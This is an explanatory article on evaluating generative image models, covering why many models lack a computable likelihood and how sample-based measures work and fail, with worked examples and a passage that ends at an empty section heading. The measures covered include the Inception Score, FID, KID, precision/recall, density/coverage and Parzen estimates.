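# Evaluating Generative Models Without a Computable Likelihood: Fréchet Inception Distance and Other Sample-Based Measures

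## What a likelihood measures, and why many models lack one that can be computed

A generative model of images is a program fitted to a collection of real images so that it produces new images of the same kind. Researchers evaluate these models in two main ways. They can measure the model's likelihood, which is how much probability it assigns to real images it was not trained on. Or they can draw images from the model and compare them with real ones, most often using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a distance between summary statistics of the two sets. Likelihood is the older measure and has a firmer theoretical basis, but for many of the best image generators, nobody can compute it, or computing it takes far more computation than producing an image.

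Borji (2018), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, divides generative models into explicit models, which have a likelihood function, and implicit models, which provide only a procedure for drawing samples. The boundary is less clear in practice, because several families have a likelihood that is defined mathematically but cannot be computed.

### Average log-likelihood, KL divergence and compression

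Write $q(x)$ for the probability that a model assigns to an image $x$, and take $N$ real images held back from training. The average log-likelihood is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log q(x_i).$$

A higher score is better. The logarithm heavily penalizes omissions, so a model that gives even one held-out image zero probability scores minus infinity, however well it does on the rest. If a model treats pixel values as continuous, $q$ is a density (probability per unit of volume), which can exceed 1.

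The theoretical case for this number rests on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Shannon (2020), in *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training*, gives the definition, for a data distribution $p$ and a model $q$, as

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \int p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, dx.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the data and model distributions coincide and positive otherwise. With unlimited test images, the negative average log-likelihood equals the entropy of the data plus this divergence, as *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators* (2026) sets out. The entropy doesn't depend on the model, so ranking models by average log-likelihood is the same as ranking them by KL divergence. But nobody knows the entropy of natural images, so the average log-likelihood can show which of two models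 is closer to the data but not how close either one is.

Compression gives the same quantity a more concrete meaning. Suppose a source emits the symbol A half the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each. A code matched to the source uses 1 bit for A and 2 bits for B or C, an average of 1.5 bits per symbol. A model that gives all three symbols equal probability implies a code of $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits per symbol. The extra 0.085 bits per symbol are the KL divergence from the source to the model. For images, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge point out in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2015) that the negative log-likelihood of a discrete model, in base 2, is the average number of bits that a lossless code based on the model needs.

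Papers usually report this code length in bits per dimension, meaning bits per stored number, and lower is better. A 32-by-32 colour image, the format used in the CIFAR-10 collection, has 3,072 numbers, each of which takes 8 bits when uncompressed. A score of 2.99 bits per dimension corresponds to a file of about 9,200 bits, or 1,150 bytes, compared with 3,072 bytes for the raw image.

Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A model with a continuous density could raise its likelihood without limit by placing ever narrower spikes of density on those 256 values. Researchers therefore add uniform noise one unit wide to every value, and Theis and colleagues prove that the average log-likelihood on the noisy images cannot exceed that of a corresponding discrete model on the originals.

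KL divergence penalises a model far more for missing part of the data than for producing things the data do not contain. Theis and colleagues illustrated this by fitting a single round Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) to data drawn from a mixture of several. Minimising KL divergence gave a broad Gaussian that covered all the data along with the empty space between the clusters. Minimising either of two other measures, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the maximum mean discrepancy, gave a narrow Gaussian that covered only one cluster. A model with a high likelihood may therefore still generate images that look like nothing in the data.

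### Models with an exact likelihood

An autoregressive model generates an image one value at a time, each conditional on the values already produced. By the chain rule of probability,

$$q(x) = q(x_1)\, q(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdots q(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1}),$$

and the network outputs every factor, so the log-likelihood is a sum of known terms. The price falls on generation, which has to run in sequence: 3,072 draws for a CIFAR-10 image. Aharoni and Pfister (2026), in *Conservation Laws for Diffusion Models*, add that errors can grow over a long sequence, as each step builds on earlier output that may already have drifted from the data.

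Normalizing flows avoid the sequence. A flow turns a vector of random noise $z$, with as many entries as the image has values, into an image through a chain of invertible layers. Each image then comes from exactly one $z$, and anyone can run the layers backwards to find it. The change-of-variables formula supplies the likelihood:

$$\log q(x) = \log p(z) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial z}{\partial x} \right|.$$

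The determinant corrects the density for stretching. In one dimension, a map that doubles every length spreads the same probability over twice the length, which halves the density. For an unrestricted network, the computation needed for the determinant grows with the cube of the number of dimensions, so designers use only layers whose determinants take little computation. OuYang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Step Boltzmann Generators via Scalable Likelihood Flow Maps*, note that these limits can substantially narrow the range of distributions a flow can represent.

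### Integrals and constants that nobody can evaluate

Many models generate an image in two stages: they draw a short list of hidden numbers $z$, and then draw an image $x$ from a distribution that depends on $z$. The likelihood of a given image has to count every $z$ that could have produced it:

$$q(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\, p(z)\, dz.$$

Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016) explain in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* why averaging $p(x \mid z)$ over many random values of $z$ fails to estimate the likelihood. The values of $z$ that could plausibly have produced a particular image occupy a tiny region, and random draws from the broad distribution $p(z)$ almost never land there.

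Variational autoencoders handle the problem by training a second network, the encoder, which takes an image and proposes a distribution $r(z \mid x)$ over the hidden numbers behind it. That yields a lower bound:

$$\log q(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{r(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(r(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\big).$$

The bound is computable, but the gap between it and the true value depends on how good the encoder is, and Wu and colleagues caution that the size of that gap may be hard to determine. A model with a higher bound therefore may not have a higher likelihood. Borji still classifies variational autoencoders as explicit models.

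Energy-based models lack a computable likelihood for a different reason. The network gives each image a number $E(x)$, its energy, and the model's probability is $e^{-E(x)}/Z$. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one, so it is the sum of $e^{-E(x)}$ over all possible images. For 32-by-32 colour images at 8 bits there are $256^{3072}$ of them, roughly a 1 followed by 7,400 zeros, which is too many to sum over directly. $Z$ cancels in the ratio of two images' probabilities under one model, but comparing the probabilities two models give the same image requires both models' constants.

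### Why a GAN gives real images a density of zero

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has a generator that turns a list of random numbers into an image and a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator trains until the second network can no longer tell them apart well. This training doesn't use a likelihood, and in general there is none to recover afterwards.

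A generator with one random input and two outputs shows the reason. It draws $z$ from a standard Gaussian and outputs the point $(z, z^2)$, so every output lies on a parabola. The point $(1, 1.1)$ is about 0.044 away from the curve. A disc of radius 0.04 around it contains no possible output, so the probability of landing in that disc is zero, and so is the density at its centre. Around $(1, 1)$, which is on the curve, an output lands in a disc of small radius $r$ with probability about $0.22\,r$. Dividing by the disc's area, $\pi r^2$, gives about $0.07/r$, which grows without limit as the disc shrinks.

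Adding noise to the outputs repairs this. If each output receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in both directions, the curve becomes a thin band and every point in the plane has a positive, finite density. The value then depends heavily on the choice of $\sigma$:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Log-density at $(1, 1.1)$, just off the curve | Log-density at $(1, 1)$, on the curve |
|---|---|---|
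| 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| 0.01 | −8.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.001 | −965 | 3.8 |
| none | minus infinity | infinite |

An image generator that turns 100 random numbers into 3,072 pixel values usually produces outputs that lie on surfaces of at most 100 dimensions inside a 3,072-dimensional space. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) shows that such a set has zero volume. A real photograph will almost certainly lie off the surface, and Balaji, Hassani and colleagues (2019) write in *Entropic GANs meet VAEs* that there is no way to assign such an image a sensible likelihood. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) point out in *Wasserstein GAN* that the KL divergence from data to model is then infinite or undefined. Two GANs of very different quality would both have a log-likelihood of minus infinity. Researchers have estimated likelihoods for GANs by adding noise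 and sampling, but those estimates describe the noisy model.

Lacking a computable likelihood does not make a GAN a bad model of images. Like a GAN's samples, real images probably occupy a low-dimensional part of the space of all pixel arrays. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) argues that GANs therefore have the right kind of structure, while likelihood-based models start from a wrong assumption by spreading density over the full space. If so, the missing likelihood is due as much to densities being a poor fit for images as to a shortcoming of GANs.

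### Diffusion models: a bound, or an expensive number

A diffusion model is trained to estimate the original image from a copy with noise added. The amount of noise varies, up to the point where nothing of the image remains. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Flow-matching models are closely related, and learn a velocity that moves a sample along a path from noise to an image.

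Diffusion models in their original form, with a fixed number of steps, give only a bound on the likelihood, made up of one term per step. Ai, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* that evaluating the likelihood of a single image takes hundreds to thousands of network evaluations.

Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, found a way to an actual value. They treated the noising as a continuous process and showed that its random path has a deterministic counterpart, the probability-flow differential equation, with the same distribution of images at every noise level. A deterministic, reversible flow permits a change of variables. Starting from a real image $x_0$, the solver follows the velocity $v$ up to pure noise $x_T$, and

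$$\log q(x_0) = \log p_T(x_T) + \int_0^T \nabla \cdot v(x_t, t)\, dt.$$

The quantity inside the integral is the divergence of the velocity, which measures how fast the flow is expanding or contracting around the image. Song and colleagues used this method to reach 2.99 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, a record at the time.

The integral requires heavy computation. Ai and colleagues estimate that an accurate value takes 100 to 1,000 network evaluations. Computing the divergence exactly also takes a separate pass through the network for each dimension, or between 300,000 and 3 million passes in all for a CIFAR-10 image. Nearly everyone uses Hutchinson's estimator instead, which probes the network with a random vector and is correct on average but noisy. Jagwani, Thorp and colleagues (2026), in *StAD*, measured the noise on an astronomical problem with 26 dimensions, which is small enough to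 compute the exact answer. A single random probe missed the exact log-likelihood by 4.8 on average, but the errors nearly cancelled across the test set, so the estimator suits averages better than single images.

*A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) describes the resulting likelihood as typically approximate, because both the trained network and the numerical solver are, although papers often call it exact. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) explains that one trained network defines two distributions, one for the sampler that adds fresh randomness at each step and one for the deterministic sampler. They agree only if the network is perfect. The differential equation gives the likelihood for the deterministic sampler. For the random sampler, the likelihood of a given image cannot be computed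 exactly, according to *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022).

Aharoni and Pfister offer another way to obtain a likelihood for data made of discrete symbols, such as text or 8-bit pixels. For Gaussian noise, they show that the model's expected code length equals half the total squared denoising error across all noise levels. This sum works like the chain rule of an autoregressive model, with noise levels in place of pixels. The identity is exact if the network's predictions at different noise levels are consistent with a single distribution. Their implementation does not enforce this consistency, so they present its output as a surrogate on the likelihood scale.

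### Cheaper diffusion likelihoods

Since late 2025, several groups have reduced the computation by distillation, training a fast network to reproduce the results of a slow one. Ai and colleagues gave a flow-matching model a second output that predicts the accumulated divergence over a long stretch of the path. Their slow reference model scored 3.12 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 with 1,024 steps. With only 8 steps, the same model produced −9.93, which is impossible because a code cannot have negative length. One version of their method returned 3.12 at 8 steps, 2.87 at 4, 2.38 at 2 and 1.62 at 1. Lower scores are better, so the errors at low step counts make the model look better than it is.

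A method can also get the average right and still be wrong on individual images. OuYang and colleagues replaced that method's noisy Hutchinson target with a closed-form one and tested both versions on 64-by-64 photographs of faces. At 4 steps, both matched the reference average of 1.75 bits per dimension, but the typical error on a single image was 0.24 for the older version and 0.12 for the new one.

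Jagwani and colleagues kept the long integration but trained a small network to predict the divergence. On CIFAR-10, the number of evaluations fell from about 980 to 250 and the computation ran seven times faster. The average moved from 3.403 to 3.428 bits per dimension, and on a 32-by-32 version of the ImageNet photo collection it moved from 3.783 to 3.856. Shifts of that size don't matter for many uses, but they could reverse the ranking of two models with close scores. The small network also has to be trained, so the method saves time overall only for someone who evaluates many images.

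A fast sampler that turns noise into an image in a few steps may not be invertible, and *FALCON* (2025) points out that the change-of-variables formula then does not apply. *FALCON* therefore trains the generator to be closer to invertible. All these methods require access to the network itself, and the image tests used pictures of 64 by 64 pixels or smaller.

### Guidance

Most uses of a diffusion model call for an image of something in particular. Guidance is a sampling setting that pushes the model towards a label or a text prompt. The basic device appears in Song and colleagues, who steered a model trained without labels. The sampler follows the gradient of the log-density, the direction in which an image becomes more probable, and for a label $y$ that gradient splits into two parts:

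$$\nabla \log p_t(x \mid y) = \nabla \log p_t(x) + \nabla \log p_t(y \mid x).$$

The first part comes from the diffusion model and the second from a classifier that works on noisy images. Guidance commonly multiplies the classifier's part by a weight $w$ larger than 1, which amounts to raising $p_t(y \mid x)$ to the power $w$. Suppose two images are equally probable, and the classifier assigns the label "dog" a probability of 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other. The sampler favours the clearer dog by 1.5 to 1 without extra weight, and by about 5 to 1 with a weight of 4. Unusual dogs become rare, so fidelity (how realistic single samples are) tends to rise while diversity (how much of the real variety the samples cover) falls.

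This complicates the use of likelihood even when there is enough compute to calculate it. A likelihood computed for the trained network without guidance describes a different distribution from the one that produced the guided images. Each setting of $w$ gives a different distribution, which would need its own evaluation.

The gap between the computation needed to draw samples and the computation needed to obtain probabilities is widest in the fastest models. Ai and colleagues tested MeanFlow on CIFAR-10, where it makes a convincing image in a single network evaluation, but its likelihood at the same setting was −97.59 bits per dimension. A GAN also needs one pass per image and has no usable density, however much computation is available. A researcher can draw 50,000 images from each model in reasonable time and has to base any comparison on those samples.

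## How the sample-based measures are calculated

Most measures that compare generated images with real ones follow the same procedure. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) divides it into three stages. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of numbers, a statistical method summarises the lists from each set of images, and a formula compares the two summaries. The first stage is needed because pixels are a poor basis for comparison. Shifting a photograph by one pixel makes no visible difference, but it changes almost every pixel value and can make the measured distance between the copy and the original large.

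### Inception-v3 and its 2,048 features

The network is usually Inception-v3, an image classifier introduced in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) and trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual competition based on this collection, which began in 2010 and drew entries from more than fifty institutions. The version of ImageNet that most researchers use has over 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, according to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016). The categories include "sea snake", "sandwich" and "vase", and online crowd workers supplied most of the labels.

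Inception-v3 takes a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers. Smaller images, such as those in CIFAR-10, have to be enlarged first. After 42 layers, the network has reduced the image to an 8-by-8 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. A pooling layer then averages over the grid to produce the feature vector, a list of 2,048 numbers. For classification, one more layer converts this vector into 1,000 probabilities, one per category. The top-ranked category was wrong for 21.2% of test photographs, and the right category was missing from the top five for 5.6%.

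Each entry in the feature vector gives the average strength of one learned pattern across the picture. Training produced patterns that help separate the 1,000 categories, so two photographs of beagles on different lawns tend to have similar vectors even though their pixels have little in common.

### The Inception Score

The oldest of the widely used measures takes the 1,000 probabilities instead of the feature vector. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, wanted a substitute for human judges, whose verdicts varied with the set-up of the task and became much harsher once the judges received feedback on their mistakes. Write $p(y \mid x)$ for the classifier's probabilities for a generated image $x$, and $p(y)$ for the average of those probabilities over all generated images. The Inception Score is

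$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big).$$

The Inception Score can range from 1 to 1,000, and higher is better. It is high when the classifier assigns each image confidently to one category and the images together cover many categories. A generator that makes unmistakable pictures of ten categories, equally often, scores 10. If the classifier instead splits its probability evenly between two of the ten categories on every image, the score drops to 5. A generator that makes pictures of only one category scores 1, however good they are. Salimans and colleagues recommended using about 50,000 images because part of the score measures variety.

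The formula does not use real images. Borji points out that a model that memorised one example of each ImageNet category would score highly. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, found that real images can also score worse than generated ones. They trained eight GANs on photographs of bedrooms, and the GANs scored between 2.40 and 3.46, while held-out real photographs scored 2.36. Bedrooms do not correspond to a spread of ImageNet categories, so a realistic set of bedroom pictures need not score well.

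### The Fréchet Inception Distance, step by step

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced FID to bring real images into the comparison. They started from the fact that two distributions are identical if every function in a sufficiently rich family has the same average under both. Checking a whole family is impractical, so they kept only the averages of the features and of products of two features. These amount to a mean and a covariance. The calculation has four steps:

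1. Run every real image in the reference set through Inception-v3 as far as the last pooling layer, and keep the feature vectors.
2. Compute the mean $\mu_r$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_r$ of those vectors.
3. Do the same for the generated images, which gives $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$.
4. Treat each set as a Gaussian with that mean and covariance, and compute

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2\big(\Sigma_r^{1/2}\,\Sigma_g\,\Sigma_r^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

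Each mean is a list of 2,048 numbers. Each covariance matrix has 2,048 rows and columns, with the variance of each feature on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features elsewhere. It contains about 2.1 million distinct values. Heusel and colleagues chose a Gaussian because it has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, so using it adds the fewest assumptions beyond those two quantities.

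The first term of the formula is the squared distance between the two average feature vectors. It grows when generated images differ from real ones on average, for instance by containing too much of some texture.

The second term compares how the features vary. $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_r)$ is the total variance of the real features and $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_g)$ that of the generated ones. The part with the square roots measures how much of this variation the two sets share. If the covariances are equal, it cancels the other two parts and the term is zero. If the features are uncorrelated in both sets, the term is the sum, over all features, of the squared difference between each feature's real and generated standard deviations. The term also depends on correlations, so a generator could match every feature's mean and variance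 and still score badly because the features occur in the wrong combinations.

Heusel and colleagues wrote the square root as $(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}$, which has the same trace as the symmetric version above. Their equation defines a squared distance, and papers report that squared value as the FID.

### The link to optimal transport

*A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) traces the formula to a 1957 paper in which the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet studied distances between probability distributions. Each distribution can be pictured as a heap of earth, where moving a unit of earth takes effort equal to the square of the distance it travels. Optimal transport is the problem of finding the way to turn one heap into the other with the least total effort. That minimum is the square of the Wasserstein-2 distance, another name for the Fréchet distance used here.

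Optimal transport between two arbitrary distributions in 2,048 dimensions is hard to compute, but for two Gaussians the FID formula gives the exact squared distance. Dowson and Landau derived the multivariate formula in 1982. Wu explains that for other distributions with the same means and covariances, the formula gives a lower bound on the squared distance. An FID of zero therefore guarantees only that the means and covariances match.

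### A worked example with one feature

With a single feature, the formula can be derived in a few lines. Pair every real value with a generated value. The average squared gap within the pairs is

$$(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_g^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_r\sigma_g,$$

where $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_g$ are the standard deviations and $\rho$ is the correlation between the paired values. The cheapest pairing makes $\rho$ as large as possible. It matches the smallest real value with the smallest generated one, the next smallest with the next, and so on. For two Gaussians this gives $\rho = 1$, and the cost becomes

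$$(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2.$$

Suppose the feature measures how much grass a picture contains, and has mean 0 and standard deviation 2 over the real images. A generator with mean 1 and standard deviation 2 puts too much grass in its pictures, and its FID is $1^2 + 0^2 = 1$. A generator with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has the right amount on average but only half the real variation, and its FID is $0^2 + 1^2 = 1$. A generator with mean 0 and standard deviation 3 varies too much, and its FID is also 1. The three generators have the same FID even though their faults differ and would need different fixes.

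### The standard protocol

Heusel and colleagues compared 50,000 generated images with every image in the training set. FID scores are comparable only when they are computed from the same number of images, because FID computed from fewer images is too high on average. The mean and covariance for the real images need computing only once for each dataset, and anyone can then reuse them.

When the training set is the reference, a generator that only returned randomly chosen training images would have an FID close to zero, even though it produced no new images.

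### Kernel Inception Distance

Bińkowski and colleagues objected to the Gaussian step. Inception features are never negative, because the network replaces negative values with zero, and about 2% of them are typically exactly zero. A Gaussian has no lower limit and no such pile-up at one value. Their alternative, the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), uses the same 2,048 features but fits no distribution to them. It relies on a kernel, a function that gives a similarity for any two feature vectors:

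$$k(x, y) = \Big(\tfrac{1}{d}\,x^{\top} y + 1\Big)^3, \qquad d = 2048.$$

With $m$ generated vectors $x_i$ and $n$ real vectors $y_j$, the estimate is

$$\mathrm{KID} = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(x_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(y_i, y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j).$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each set, and the third subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, a pair with one vector from each set is on average as similar as a pair from a single set, and the terms cancel. The sums leave out each vector's comparison with itself, which would inflate the similarity within a set. This makes the estimate unbiased, so its average over repeated draws equals the true value at any sample size, although a single estimate can be slightly below zero.

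Multiplying out the cube shows what KID compares. With one feature, its true value is

$$3\,(\Delta \mathbb{E}[x])^2 + 3\,(\Delta \mathbb{E}[x^2])^2 + (\Delta \mathbb{E}[x^3])^2,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the generated and the real average. The first two parts cover much the same ground as FID. The third adds skewness, the extent to which a distribution leans to one side, which FID ignores.

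The computation for KID grows with the square of the number of images, so Bińkowski and colleagues averaged 100 estimates, each from 1,000 images. In their experiment on bedroom images, KID and FID ranked all eight GANs in the same order. KID also has FID's main limitation as a diagnostic tool, which is that it reduces every kind of fault to one number.

### Precision and recall

Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, showed that this limitation affects real models. They trained two GANs on handwritten digits and obtained FIDs of 32 and 29. One drew realistic digits but left out some of the ten, and the other drew poor digits that seemed to cover all ten. Two GANs trained on celebrity faces, with FIDs of 65 and 62, differed in a similar way. Sajjadi and colleagues proposed reporting precision, which measures how much of the generator's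 output belongs to the real distribution, and recall, which measures how much of the real distribution the generator covers.

Sajjadi and colleagues define precision and recall by splitting each distribution into a shared part $\mu$ and a remainder. The real distribution is $P = \beta\mu + (1-\beta)\nu_P$ and the generated one is $Q = \alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)\nu_Q$, where $\alpha$ is precision and $\beta$ is recall. Suppose real images are half cats and half dogs, and a generator produces only perfect cats. Precision can then reach 1, but recall cannot exceed 0.5. When both distributions contain the same kinds of image in different proportions, the mismatch can lower either precision or recall, so the method returns a curve of possible pairs. In practice, they sorted the Inception features into 20 clusters and compared how many real and generated images fell into each.

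Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, replaced the curve with two numbers and the clusters with regions built from nearest neighbours. Their method draws a sphere around every real feature vector, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest real neighbour. The spheres together form an estimate of the region that real images occupy. A second set of spheres, around the generated vectors, gives the generator's region. Then

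$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{generated images inside the real region}}{\text{all generated images}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{real images inside the generated region}}{\text{all real images}}.$$

Precision measures whether the generated images look real, and recall measures whether the generator could have produced the real ones. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used $k = 3$ and 50,000 images of each kind, with features from VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier. Inception-v3 features gave very similar results. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) shows that scores of this sort correspond to the end points of precision and recall curves.

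The method can also be used on data other than photographs. *Scalable Single-Cell Gene Expression Generation with Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) applies it to gene activity in cells, replacing the image network with a standard statistical compression of the data.

### What FID hides in practice

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared four versions of StyleGAN, a GAN for faces. The versions differed in training time and in truncation, a setting that improves quality but reduces variety by keeping the generator's random inputs close to typical values. Two versions had almost equal FIDs, although one made high-quality faces with reduced variety and the other made varied faces that were nearly all visibly broken. Precision was much lower for the version with broken faces, and recall was lower for the less varied one. The version with the best FID of the four made some distorted faces.

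FID can also look good when a generator misses most of the variety in its subject. BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, had very low recall for lemons and broccoli but quite good FIDs. Pictures of lemons already resemble one another, so missing much of their variation changes the covariance only slightly.

The StyleGAN results suggest that FID gives more weight to variety than to quality. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) found that the balance depends on the reference set. Recall explained more of the differences in FID than precision did on varied collections such as ImageNet and COCO, a set of everyday scenes, but precision explained more on two collections of faces. One of these was FFHQ, which was also used in the StyleGAN comparison, where recall had seemed to affect FID more. The balance may therefore also depend on which models are compared.

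Kynkäänniemi and colleagues observed that papers reporting a record FID almost always showed images from a truncated version of the model, which often had a worse FID.

### Density and coverage

Naeem and colleagues found that outliers distort nearest-neighbour regions. A real image far from all the others has distant neighbours, so its sphere is very large, and a generator can raise its precision by placing many images inside it. Generators also often produce outliers, which can inflate recall because the large spheres around them can include real images that the generator could never make.

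Density, a proposed replacement for precision, counts how many of the spheres around real images contain each generated image, while precision only checks whether any do. Density is the average count divided by $k$. In one constructed example, precision was 100% because the generated points clustered around a real outlier, while density was 60%. Density is not a probability density, and it can exceed 1.

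Coverage, which replaces recall, is the share of real images whose sphere contains at least one generated image. Only the real images have spheres, so unusual generated images cannot inflate the result, and the spheres need to be computed only once for each dataset.

A perfect generator has an expected density of exactly 1. Its expected coverage approaches $1 - 1/2^k$ as the number of images grows, whatever the data look like. Naeem and colleagues recommend $k = 5$ with 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images, which gives an expected coverage of about 0.97. Precision and recall have no such simple formula, so it is harder to tell what values a perfect generator should reach.

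*A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) finds density unreliable for large samples because, under fairly general conditions, it tends to 1 even for a flawed generator. The spheres are smaller where real images are more crowded, so a generated image inside the real region lies in about $k$ of them wherever it falls. Real outliers can still inflate density, and *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) limits the radii of the spheres to counter this.

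The one-feature example shows how much these measures differ in their sensitivity to the same faults. The real data again have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The values assume large samples, with $k = 5$ for coverage and $d = 1$ in the KID kernel.

| Generator | FID | KID | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (mean 0, deviation 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Shifted (mean 1, deviation 2) | 1 | 175 | 0.94 |
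| Too narrow (mean 0, deviation 1) | 1 | 27 | 0.79 |
| Too wide (mean 0, deviation 3) | 1 | 75 | 0.95 |

KID is worst for the shifted generator, where the cubed values contribute 169 of its 175 points. Coverage is worst for the narrow generator, which rarely reaches the outer part of the real data. Density tends to 1 in every row. With 50,000 samples and $k = 3$, precision and recall would stay above 0.9 in every row, since nearly every value from one of these bell curves falls within the range of the samples from the other. Both measures check only whether an image falls inside a region, not how often images fall in each part of it.

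### Why FID became the standard

By 2019, two years after FID was introduced, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues were calling it the de facto standard for deciding whether a new technique was an improvement. Part of the reason is that FID takes little compute. Inception-v3 needs about 4.8 billion operations per image, so one graphics processor can score 50,000 images in minutes. Unlike a likelihood, FID needs only the images, so it can compare a GAN, a diffusion model and an autoregressive model on one scale, even if the developers keep the networks private.

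FID also needs no labels for the images under evaluation. Inception-v3 was trained on labelled images, but anyone can use the trained network on unlabelled ones.

A third advantage of FID is that it reacts to a loss of either fidelity or diversity. Sajjadi and colleagues tested this on real images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, by comparing a reference set of five classes with sets containing between one and ten. FID got worse both when classes were missing and when extra ones appeared, while the Inception Score mostly rose as classes were added. Borji notes that FID can also detect a loss of variety within a class, which the Inception Score misses. He attributes FID's wide adoption to its agreement with human inspection and its sensitivity to small changes such as slight blurring. Heusel and colleagues had found early evidence of that sensitivity by damaging real images in several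 ways.

The same calculation works for other kinds of data, given a suitable feature network. Borji lists a Fréchet Video Distance, whose network recognises human actions in video clips, and versions for audio and molecules.

Once FID was widely used, researchers had a reason to keep using it, because they could compare new results with earlier ones. The network, the formula and the sample size of 50,000 images have stayed the same, so a new result on CIFAR-10 can be compared with the FID of 24.8 that Heusel and colleagues reported for their best GAN in 2017. Researchers who report only KID or coverage have far fewer earlier results to compare with. Such comparisons are fair only if both papers also prepared their images in the same way and used the same reference set.

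## How sample-based scores compare with likelihood where it is known

For some models, researchers can obtain both a likelihood and a sample-based score, then check whether the two rank the models in the same order. The first such checks tested the Parzen window estimate, which predates FID and the Inception Score and uses samples to estimate the likelihood itself.

### Parzen window estimates

Bengio, Yao and Cho (2014), in *Bounding the Test Log-Likelihood of Generative Models*, credit the method to Breuleux and colleagues, who proposed it in 2010. The researcher draws $n$ images $x'_i$ from the model, places a small Gaussian (the window) on each one, and computes the log-likelihood of held-out real images under the resulting mixture:

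$$\hat q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{N}(x;\, x'_i,\, \sigma^2 I).$$

The window width $\sigma$ is usually the one that gives the best score on a separate set of real images.

Bengio and colleagues prove that a closely related estimate of log-likelihood is too low on average. The estimated probability is correct on average, but its logarithm falls further for an underestimate than it rises for an equal overestimate. For a network with five hidden units, 30,000 samples gave an estimate of −180.7, close to the exact value of −180.2. For three larger networks, they compared the estimate with values from annealed importance sampling, a slower method explained below. Annealed importance sampling gave −57 for a deep belief network, −64 for a restricted Boltzmann machine and −77 for a deep Boltzmann machine. The sample-based estimate, with 150,000 samples, gave −325, −170 and −132, which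 reverses the ranking. Part of the error came from the sampling procedures, which moved too slowly between different kinds of image.

Theis and colleagues found a worse problem on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Real training images, which are samples from the true distribution, scored 243 nats (units of log-likelihood using the natural logarithm). A GAN scored 225 and an early diffusion model 220. They then used k-means clustering to reduce the training set to 10,000 average digits, and drew samples from those averages. This trivial model scored 313 nats, more than the real data or any other model. Its actual log-likelihood is minus infinity, because it can output only 10,000 fixed images.

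K-means produces this result because it chooses the averages that minimise the squared distance from each training image to the nearest average, and a Gaussian window gives a high value to a test image that is close to a sample in squared distance. Parzen estimates are a poor guide to progress because a worse model can score higher than the true distribution, and Theis and colleagues advised against using them at all.

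### Good likelihood with bad samples, and the reverse

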